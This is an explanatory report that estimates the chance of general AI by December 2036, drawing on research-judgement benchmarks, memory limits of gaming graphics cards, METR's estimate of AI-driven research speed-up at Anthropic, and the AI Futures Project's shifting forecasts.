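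Choosing what to study is a harder task to grade. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. If each pair counted once, a guesser would score at least as well as the model about 3% of the time, and the best of several guessers would do so more often, so the 60% is only modest evidence of skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

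Models seem better at proposing ideas than at choosing between them. According to the newsletter Rift Dispatch, scientists preferred the hypotheses of Anthropic's Mythos model in roughly 80% of blinded comparisons. This is encouraging, but it measures how promising hypotheses look before anyone tests them, and many promising hypotheses are false.

Broader tests are hard to interpret. The best model scored 12% on GDPx, a benchmark that covers biology and materials science along with fields such as law and chip design (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the score can't be compared with a skilled scientist's ability unless scientists attempt the same tasks.

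### Whether AI can learn research judgement

The pessimistic case is that learning judgement requires feedback that hardly exists. A scientist learns which questions are worth asking by watching projects succeed or fail over a career, and a company can't repeat that process a million times to train a model. The two TASTE results fit this view, because the November models did no better than the August ones, as they should have if judgement improved automatically with mathematical ability.

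But Owen and Bye's test also suggests a way to create the missing feedback. A company can hide a recent discovery from a model, ask it to find something as good, and measure the result. Each attempt in their test cost thousands of dollars. A hundred thousand attempts at $5,000 each would cost $500 million. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the money is available, at least for experiments that run on a computer. Recent discoveries that a model has never seen are scarcer, and experiments on living cells would still be slow because more money can't make cells grow much faster.

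If the October and November scores are comparable, Claude's rise from 65% to 82% on Epoch AI's tasks also supports the optimists, because it shows that AI can improve quickly at open-ended work without a perfect way to check the results. But OpenAI's score stayed at 65% over the same period, so one jump by one company's model doesn't establish a trend.

### The science condition

AI is much further along in some parts of a scientist's job than in others. Each probability below is a judgement of how likely software in a data centre is to match a skilled scientist at one part of the job by December 2036.

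| Part of the work | AI in December 2026 | Chance by December 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Little better than guessing between proposals | 60% |
| Devising hypotheses | Often attractive, sometimes recycled | 85% |
| Running experiments on a computer | Capable, but careless about set-up and luck | 90% |
| Running experiments in a laboratory | People make and test the samples | 40% |
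| Analysing results | Good at defined analyses, weak at finding what matters | 85% |
| Proving theorems | Has solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians | 99% |

If "science" means solving problems that somebody has already stated, AI doesn't need the first row or the laboratory. It is close to this standard in mathematics and may be approaching it in theoretical physics, where *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the same model as "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with gaps where it falls well behind. A clear question gives the model a target, and ten years is a long time to fill such gaps, so a probability of 90% to 95% is reasonable.

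A research programme also requires someone to choose the questions, notice when a result is wrong or unexpected, and decide what to do next. Multiplying the probabilities of the four thinking parts as if they were unrelated (0.60 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.85) gives 39%, which is too low because the parts depend on much the same judgement. Software that can choose good questions will probably also recognise an important result. If success at choosing questions raises the chance of success at everything else to 90%, the total is 0.60 × 0.90, or 54%. A sceptic who is impressed by TASTE might use 40% and 85%, which gives 34%. An optimist who expects companies to train judgement directly might use 75% and 95%, which gives 71%.

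Including laboratory work lowers the estimate again. If software that can run a research programme has a 50% chance of also handling the equipment as well as a trained person, the estimate falls from 54% to 27%.

By definition, general AI only has to match skilled people, and many skilled scientists spend years on questions that a supervisor chose for them. That is a good reason not to require AI to run a full research programme. But a list of solved problems is not quite enough, because even a junior scientist must notice when her experiment has gone wrong, and Astra did not. A forecaster who requires this kind of judgement, but not the ability to choose a whole field's questions, might reasonably estimate a probability of 70% to 80%.

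## Running on modest hardware: what fits on one gaming card

The estimates for programming and science leave out the desktop requirement. People have run language models on home computers for several years and tested them on the same benchmarks as the largest models, so forecasters can extrapolate from those results.

### Memory, speed and the length of reasoning

Memory is usually the tightest limit. A model runs at full speed on a graphics card only if its parameters fit in the card's own memory. The space they need is

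bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits each, 40 billion parameters take 20 GB, which fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB. A trillion parameters take 500 GB, which would require 16 of those cards. Some open-weight models are even larger, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026), and would require 44 cards.

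A model also needs memory for a cache of intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read or written. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters on the RTX 5090, or 27 billion on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. Long reasoning can increase the cache to 20,000 tokens, which takes about 16 GB and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090.

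Speed depends mostly on how fast the card can read its memory, because it must read every parameter the model uses to produce each token:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / bytes read per token

An RTX 4090 reads about a trillion bytes a second, so a model that takes up 15 GB can produce at most about 67 tokens a second. A million tokens of reasoning would take at least four hours.

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which reads only a small share of the parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. The whole model must still be in memory, because the next token may need any of the other parameters, but reading so few at a time makes it practical to keep most of them in the computer's slower ordinary memory.

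Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter model with a single RTX 4090. The model produced 43 to 79 tokens a second but took over three minutes to start answering a question about a 128,000-token log. The machine also had a server processor and used about 500 GB of ordinary memory. One person could buy such a machine, but it is very different from a gaming desktop.

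### How far one card trails the best models

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far models that can run on one gaming card lagged behind the best models. It fitted one straight line to the top small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Doctorate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
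| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. Just under eight months later, a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 53.

The four results are not independent, because the index includes the first two benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, since LM Arena has no answer key to tune a model to and showed the longest lag. But small models' ratings there were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

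Epoch AI's dated list of its work on *Open-weight models* has no newer single-card measurement through October 2026, but other figures allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, takes 15 GB at 4 bits and scores 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 48 on the same version of the index. So the lag was a little over five months. It was probably longer on an actual card, because compressing a model to 4 bits typically lowers its score by 1 to 3 points.

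The lag is longer on Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index, where a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scores 144.9. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, ten months earlier. Both checks give results close to the 2025 range, so gaming cards had not fallen further behind on these measures by the spring of 2026.

Small models have improved since then too. Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 on a newer, harder version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). That is 5 points above Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba's previous generation, and 3 below OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

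### Open-weight models of any size

Home users can normally run only open-weight models, so a desktop can't be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind on Epoch AI's index, counting it as level with a closed model unless the closed one was significantly better. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, which suggests a lag of about seven months.

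*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The delay since a capability first existed may therefore be longer than any of these figures.

Open models also lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models* measures, on 17 benchmarks, how long open models took to pass each score that a closed model had already passed. They were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Part of the difference may come from faults at the outside companies that ran the open models for some of the private tests.

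The gap between open and closed models can also depend on the length of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. It performed about as well as a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on longer exercises.

A good score doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, either. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 was about four months behind on benchmarks in January 2025, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. But they think the 2026 models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

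If private tests would nearly double the lag for small models too, a gaming card is one to two years behind. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a 32 GB card to match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed model with the same score, so the total lag would be about 21 months, near the top of that range.

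### What falling prices add

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, the thousandfold gap in running cost between the Forecasting Research Institute's limit and a gaming desktop would close in 2.7 years (log(1,000) / log(13)) rather than five.

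The rate at which costs fall varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold a year on a harder set. At those rates, closing a thousandfold gap would take about two years on the first set and about six on the harder one.

A lower price also doesn't always mean a smaller model. A data centre lowers its cost per user by serving many users each time it reads the model's parameters, which a computer with one user can't do. Companies can also cut prices by accepting lower profits. *The Price of Progress* finds that running the newest frontier models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they are bigger and reason for longer. If general AI first appears as one of these expensive systems, it will have to shrink more than today's models to fit on one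 gaming card.

### Why capable models keep getting smaller

Better hardware explains only a small part of the progress. The RTX 5090 has a third more memory than the RTX 4090. The most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB of memory from 2024 to 2026, while the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. If gaming cards' memory grows by another third about every two and a half years, a card sold in 2036 will have about 100 GB. That is enough for roughly 170 billion parameters at 4 bits, about a sixteenth as many as Kimi K3 has.

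Most of the gain comes from the models themselves. One method is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version trained on output from its much larger R1, and that version scored 62%. Both versions have 32 billion parameters, so the newer one needs no more memory on the card.

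Better training data and more training in reasoning also help. In May 2024 the best model for the 128 GB laptop had 70 billion parameters and scored 10. Two years later, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with 27 billion parameters.

Storing parameters at lower precision saves memory. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the memory they take by three quarters, and some developers go further. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash fits 284 billion parameters into 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits each, by keeping the most sensitive parts at 8 bits and compressing the rest heavily. Precision can't go much lower, since a parameter stored in 2 bits can take only four values.

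### Why general AI may not shrink as fast

A small computer handles short benchmark questions much better than research. Claude's work on the zeta function in August used about 60 copies of the model at once. Copies on one card can share the parameters, but each needs its own cache. With a 27-billion-parameter model loaded, a 32 GB card has room for only two caches of 8,000 tokens, so the card would need about a month to do what 60 copies do in a day. Newer model designs use smaller caches, so more copies should fit.

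This slowness rules out general AI on a desktop only if such AI depends on large teams or enormous searches. People also work slowly, and software that takes a week to do what a scientist does in a week still matches the scientist.

Broad knowledge may be harder to compress than skill at reasoning. A scientist often has to recall an obscure result from another field, and a small model can store fewer of these. It can look facts up, but only if it has stored enough to search for the right thing. Another approach is to store some of the knowledge separately. Qwen4-35B-A3B has about 20 billion further parameters in a lookup table, according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), and Qwen's download page lists 57 billion in total. The advertised memory requirement of 18 GB is about what the main 35 billion parameters take at 4 bits each, so the table can presumably stay in ordinary memory. Byrnes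 estimates that a brain stores at most 100 GB of useful information, which also suggests that a desktop could hold enough knowledge, but this estimate is much less certain than a test on a working model.

Developers may also keep general AI to themselves. Alibaba released the small Qwen4 model but not the parameters of its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen4-Max. Some critics want less openness. Papadatos, for example, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". If developers agree, outsiders may be unable to run a desktop version even if one exists. That would matter only on the strict reading of the question.

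### The chance of a desktop version by 2036

A forecaster can turn this evidence into a conditional probability with two judgements. The first, *c*, is the chance that general AI can ever fit on the kind of desktop on sale by 2036. The second, *h*, is the median delay in years if it can. If general AI first runs in a data centre *t* years before December 2036, a simple formula for the chance that it reaches a desktop in time is

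*P* = *c* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

For example, if *c* is 75%, *h* is two years and general AI arrives at the end of 2031, then *t* is 5 and the result is 0.75 × (1 − 2^(−2.5)), or 62%.

| General AI first runs in a data centre at the end of | Sceptic: *c* = 50%, *h* = 4 | Middle: *c* = 75%, *h* = 2 | Optimist: *c* = 90%, *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| 2031 | 29% | 62% | 87% |
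| 2033 | 20% | 48% | 79% |
| 2035 | 8% | 22% | 45% |

The optimist uses the single-card lag on public benchmarks without adjusting it. The middle forecaster allows for private tests, and the sceptic expects a delay closer to those estimated from prices. The values of *c* are less certain than the delays, because nobody can tell from existing models how many parameters general AI needs. Someone who uses the strict reading should also multiply their estimate by the chance that a developer releases the model. If that chance is 80%, the middle forecaster's 62% becomes about 50%.

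Multiplying *c* by the probability of general AI by December 2036 overstates the chance of a desktop version by then, because general AI could arrive too late to shrink before the deadline. If it is equally likely to arrive at the end of each year from 2027 to 2036, the average chance of a desktop version in time is 24% for the sceptic, 50% for the middle forecaster and 72% for the optimist.

The two judgements may also depend on the arrival date. General AI that arrives in 2028 would probably be built much like today's models, which have shrunk quickly. If it doesn't arrive until 2035, after data centres have grown for years, it may well need far more computation than a desktop can supply. A forecaster who thinks so should use the optimist's column for early dates and the sceptic's for late ones.

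## Forecasting from AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend ten years ahead assumes that its causes stay much the same. That assumption fails if AI takes over a growing share of AI research, because each improvement then helps produce the next. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast based largely on signs that this has begun. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. They define this as the point when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

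An SAR would be very close to general AI, since it must excel at programming and at one science, the study of AI itself. It might still plan chemistry experiments poorly, however. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would exceed the standard for general AI in both programming and the thinking part of science, though it might need a data centre to run.

### How the feedback works

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed. Its engineers once wrote all their code by hand, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and now hand over hours of work to AI agents, which can pass some of it on to other agents. The last stage, recursive self-improvement, would be AI that designs and trains its successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that stage and does not consider it inevitable.

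Two things could weaken the feedback. First, AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. An AI agent may write the code for fifty experiments in a day, but if each takes a week on thousands of processors, most will have to wait. Second, improvements get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first.

A small calculation shows how much these limits matter. Suppose AI progress comes in equal steps, and the first takes 12 months. Each step makes research *m* times as fast, but the next step takes *k* times as much work, even after allowing for bigger budgets and more staff. Each step then takes *k*/*m* times as long as the one before.

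| Case | *m* | *k* | Second step | Fifth step | All five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, ideas no harder | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| Feedback, ideas no harder | 1.5 | 1 | 8 months | 2.4 months | 31 months |
| Feedback, harder ideas | 1.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 months | 6.8 months | 46 months |
| Feedback weakened by scarce computing, harder ideas | 1.2 | 1.3 | 13 months | 16.5 months | 71 months |
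| No feedback, harder ideas | 1 | 1.3 | 15.6 months | 34 months | 109 months |

Progress keeps accelerating only while *m* is larger than *k*. When *m* is 1.2 and *k* is 1.3, AI's help still saves more than three years over the five steps, but each step takes longer than the last. So a forecaster can be sure that AI is helping with AI research and still doubt that progress will keep accelerating. She would need to know both numbers to tell whether it will, and nobody has published a good measurement of either.

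### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The main evidence that the feedback is already strong comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, hiring and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

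METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and that the METR team was not unanimous about it.

Part of the estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index until October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times the old rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval reflects only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about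 equally well. Including other companies' models gave a ratio of 1.4.

The starting period also matters, because if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, an ordinary year afterwards would look like an acceleration. Unreleased models make this explanation somewhat less likely. The public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models continue the faster trend.

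AI progress can speed up without AI being the cause. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, an advance that owed little to AI doing research. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, but one researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, and for less in late 2025.

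Lifland and colleagues turn this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. A simple way to get about the same number is to take 80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range gives 1.24 to 2.6. The low end would be a useful productivity gain, while the high end would mean that AI had already transformed the company's research.

### Why staff feel much faster than the company is

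In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Anthropic also reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Both figures are far above METR's estimate of two, but they measure different things.

In a common economic model, the pace of research is

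*L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

where *L* is the amount of research labour, *C* is the computing power for experiments, and *a* is the weight of labour. If *a* is 0.25 and computing power stays fixed, staff who work 12 times as fast raise the pace only 1.9-fold. If *a* is 0.5, they raise it 3.5-fold. The polls are very loose evidence, so the close match at 0.25 may be a coincidence. But the formula shows why a 1.7-fold pace is a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold gain in each person's productivity. With *a* at 0.5, it would take 2.9 times as much labour.

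The amount of code written is an even less direct measure of research output. Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, though the standard models he uses all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation, which some of his colleagues at METR disagree with, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

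### How much of the evidence outsiders can check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers can see the headline estimate and the benchmark analysis, but not the measures of algorithmic progress, the details of bottlenecks or the evidence about training computation. METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic also removed the analysis behind that finding. The public therefore can't check whether *m* is larger than *k* in the table above.

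In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

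A non-specialist can reasonably give METR's estimate serious weight, but less than a published measurement that other researchers could repeat. In its favour, the speed-up surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a large speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, all the data came from one company that was preparing to sell shares, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself.

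### From a faster pace to a date

Lifland and colleagues used several simple methods and one detailed model to turn the faster pace into a date for an SAR.

| Method | What it assumes or extends | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing good experiments improves in a straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
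| Automation levels | AI takes over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on a capability index adds more speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI can keep improving its own software without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

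The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic over roughly the same year. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if benchmark gains slow, several of the dates will be wrong at once.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, contains a simple formula of the same kind for an Automated Coder, the earlier milestone at which AI replaces a company's software engineers. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives to programmers, *u* − 1, keeps doubling. The waiting time is

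*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is today's speed-up, *U* is the speed-up an Automated Coder would give, and *d* is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the member of the group who expects the earliest dates, used 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

His estimate of today's speed-up was partly a judgement. A METR experiment had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a speed-up of 1.04, the 2028 date moves to spring 2030. If the extra speed also doubled only once a year, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2035, so the ten-year forecast holds under much more pessimistic inputs than the 2028 date does.

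The more elaborate AI Futures Model simulates how automating coding and research changes the pace of progress, running many times with different plausible inputs. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Half of those runs reach an SAR by February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

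Keeping only the matching runs takes the 1.7 as given, but a surprising measurement can also be a mistaken one. Suppose a forecaster really believed there was a 4% chance of so large a speed-up. She thinks METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, her probability that it is real becomes

(0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 20%

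If she thinks METR would make such a mistake only 2% of the time, the answer is 56%. This calculation assumes the old model's 4% is right, but the model may have been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and could not reach a firm conclusion. Until someone finds it, the model's new dates are weaker evidence than their precision suggests.

Other forecasters who accept much of the same evidence expect an SAR later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In February 2026, METR published a simpler, eight-input model related to the AI Futures Model. At publication, it projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

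### How the group's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025, their *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. A significant part of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate all coding, an assumption that METR's estimate now contradicts.

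The dates then moved earlier three times in 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, a harder milestone | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The last change is even larger than it looks in the table. In August, Lifland thought there was a 50% chance that AI would replace programmers by January 2030. Twelve weeks later, he thought it would probably replace both programmers and researchers by the end of 2027.

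Some of these moves came from new data and others from changes of judgement. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strong performance of Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

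In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been slower than in the scenario. Yet if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true if some other part of research is holding progress back.

### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the November forecast. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

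Most of their argument is about the use of AI. Companies must reorganise their work, professions must change their rules, and regulators must decide what to allow. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. These are good reasons to doubt that general AI would transform medicine or the economy as soon as it existed, but they hardly affect the probability that it will exist within ten years.

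Kapoor and colleagues' argument about open-ended work does bear on ability. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and long, messy tasks whose results are not, and they note that most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use the first kind. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The agents were older than the best models of December 2026, and one set of rejected papers is a small sample. Still, this test is closer to an SAR's job than a benchmark index is.

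This evidence is compatible with METR's, because AI can double the pace of work on well-specified tasks while people continue to choose the questions and judge the results. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The two groups mainly disagree about whether AI will learn the remaining skills soon, and the recent speed-up is little evidence either way.

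Slow human institutions could also delay some abilities. A model can't learn from the result of a five-year drug trial until the trial ends. Companies need permits and power lines for the data centres where they run experiments. These delays matter most for biology and other laboratory sciences, and much less for programming and mathematics.

### What to make of a forecast that moves by years

A median date can move by years while the ten-year probability changes much less. In August, Lifland put the chance of an Automated Coder at 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. A straight line between those points gives about 57% by December 2036. The same method gives about 65% for his co-author Brendan Halstead, and Kokotajlo's probability for that date was already above 90%. The 57% and 65% estimates are probably a little low, since forecasters usually put more of the remaining probability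 in the earlier years. Moving to near certainty would add perhaps 30 to 40 points for Lifland and Halstead and almost nothing for Kokotajlo.

The requirement that general AI run on a desktop reduces the effect further. If general AI arrives in a data centre at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2031, its chance of running on a desktop by December 2036 rises by only 8 percentage points, under the middle assumptions about how quickly models shrink. AI systems doing research around the clock might also find ways to shrink models faster, but this is speculative.

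A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she would make it now. This group moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so they are only weak evidence that the group was reacting too slowly, and not a reason to move the date even earlier in anticipation of a fourth.

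A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. If AI's help has sped up research since late 2025, it has already shortened the doubling time in METR's chart of task lengths. A forecast that extends the recent trend therefore already includes that help, and needs adjusting only for the chance that the feedback grows stronger or fades.

The condition about a deliberate slowdown matters more for 2027 than for 2036. A two-year pause would make the SAR forecast wrong but still leave several years for general AI to be developed and made smaller. The ten-year probability would fall greatly only if a pause lasted most of the decade, or if it began soon and also stopped research on efficient models.

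Unlike most forecasts of general AI, this one can be tested soon. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to a fast view, which puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at 65%, and a slow view, which puts it at 10%. If 2027 ends without an SAR, she should lower the weight on the fast view to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90), or 28%. If one arrives, she should raise it to 87%. She may have to wait a few more months to find out, because a company could have an SAR for some time before outsiders learn of it.

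## How a non-specialist can combine the evidence into one number

The eight approaches' estimates for December 2036 range from about 2% to more than 80%. Much of that spread is because they forecast different things.

| Approach | Evidence | Figure for December 2036 | What the figure refers to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | Seventy years of research without success | 3% to 6% | AI that does virtually any cognitive task at human cost | Ignores everything AI can now do |
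| The brain | Its computing power and memory | None | A machine that matches the brain | Gives no date for finding the algorithm |
| A chain of steps | Separate estimates for each requirement | 2% to 14% | Programming and science on one gaming card | Steps overlap, and errors multiply |
| Expert panels | Judgement of specialists and superforecasters | 16% to 25% | Nearly all desk work, at up to five times a person's cost | Wording moves the answers, and recent ones were too cautious |
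| Programming trends | Length of the tasks AI can finish | 64% to 84% | A programmer's whole job, in a data centre | Test tasks are tidier than real projects |
| Results in science | Proofs and trial research assignments | 70% to 80% | The thinking part of a skilled scientist's job, in a data centre | Few good tests of judgement |
| Shrinking hardware | How soon small models match large ones | About 50%, but only if general AI arrives by then | Fitting on a gaming desktop in time | Nobody knows how large general AI will be |
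| AI that speeds up AI research | Faster progress inside one company | None (a superhuman AI researcher "likely" in 2027) | Research on AI itself, in a data centre | Outsiders can't check most of the data |

A forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that general AI exists anywhere by the deadline and the chance that it also runs on a desktop by then. Averaging the figures above would give neither, because the average would not be the probability of any particular event. She can get the second number from the hardware evidence. For the first, she could weigh the evidence on programming, science and research speed herself, but people who have spent years on these questions have already done so and disagree, so she has to decide how far to trust each of them.

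### Judging experts without matching their knowledge

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

Arguments are hard for laypeople to use directly, because they usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true. They can still notice which experts answer objections. If one expert answers each of a rival's points and the rival never answers the first expert's, that is some sign that the first expert knows more. A quick and polished manner is a much weaker sign, since people can learn it without learning the subject.

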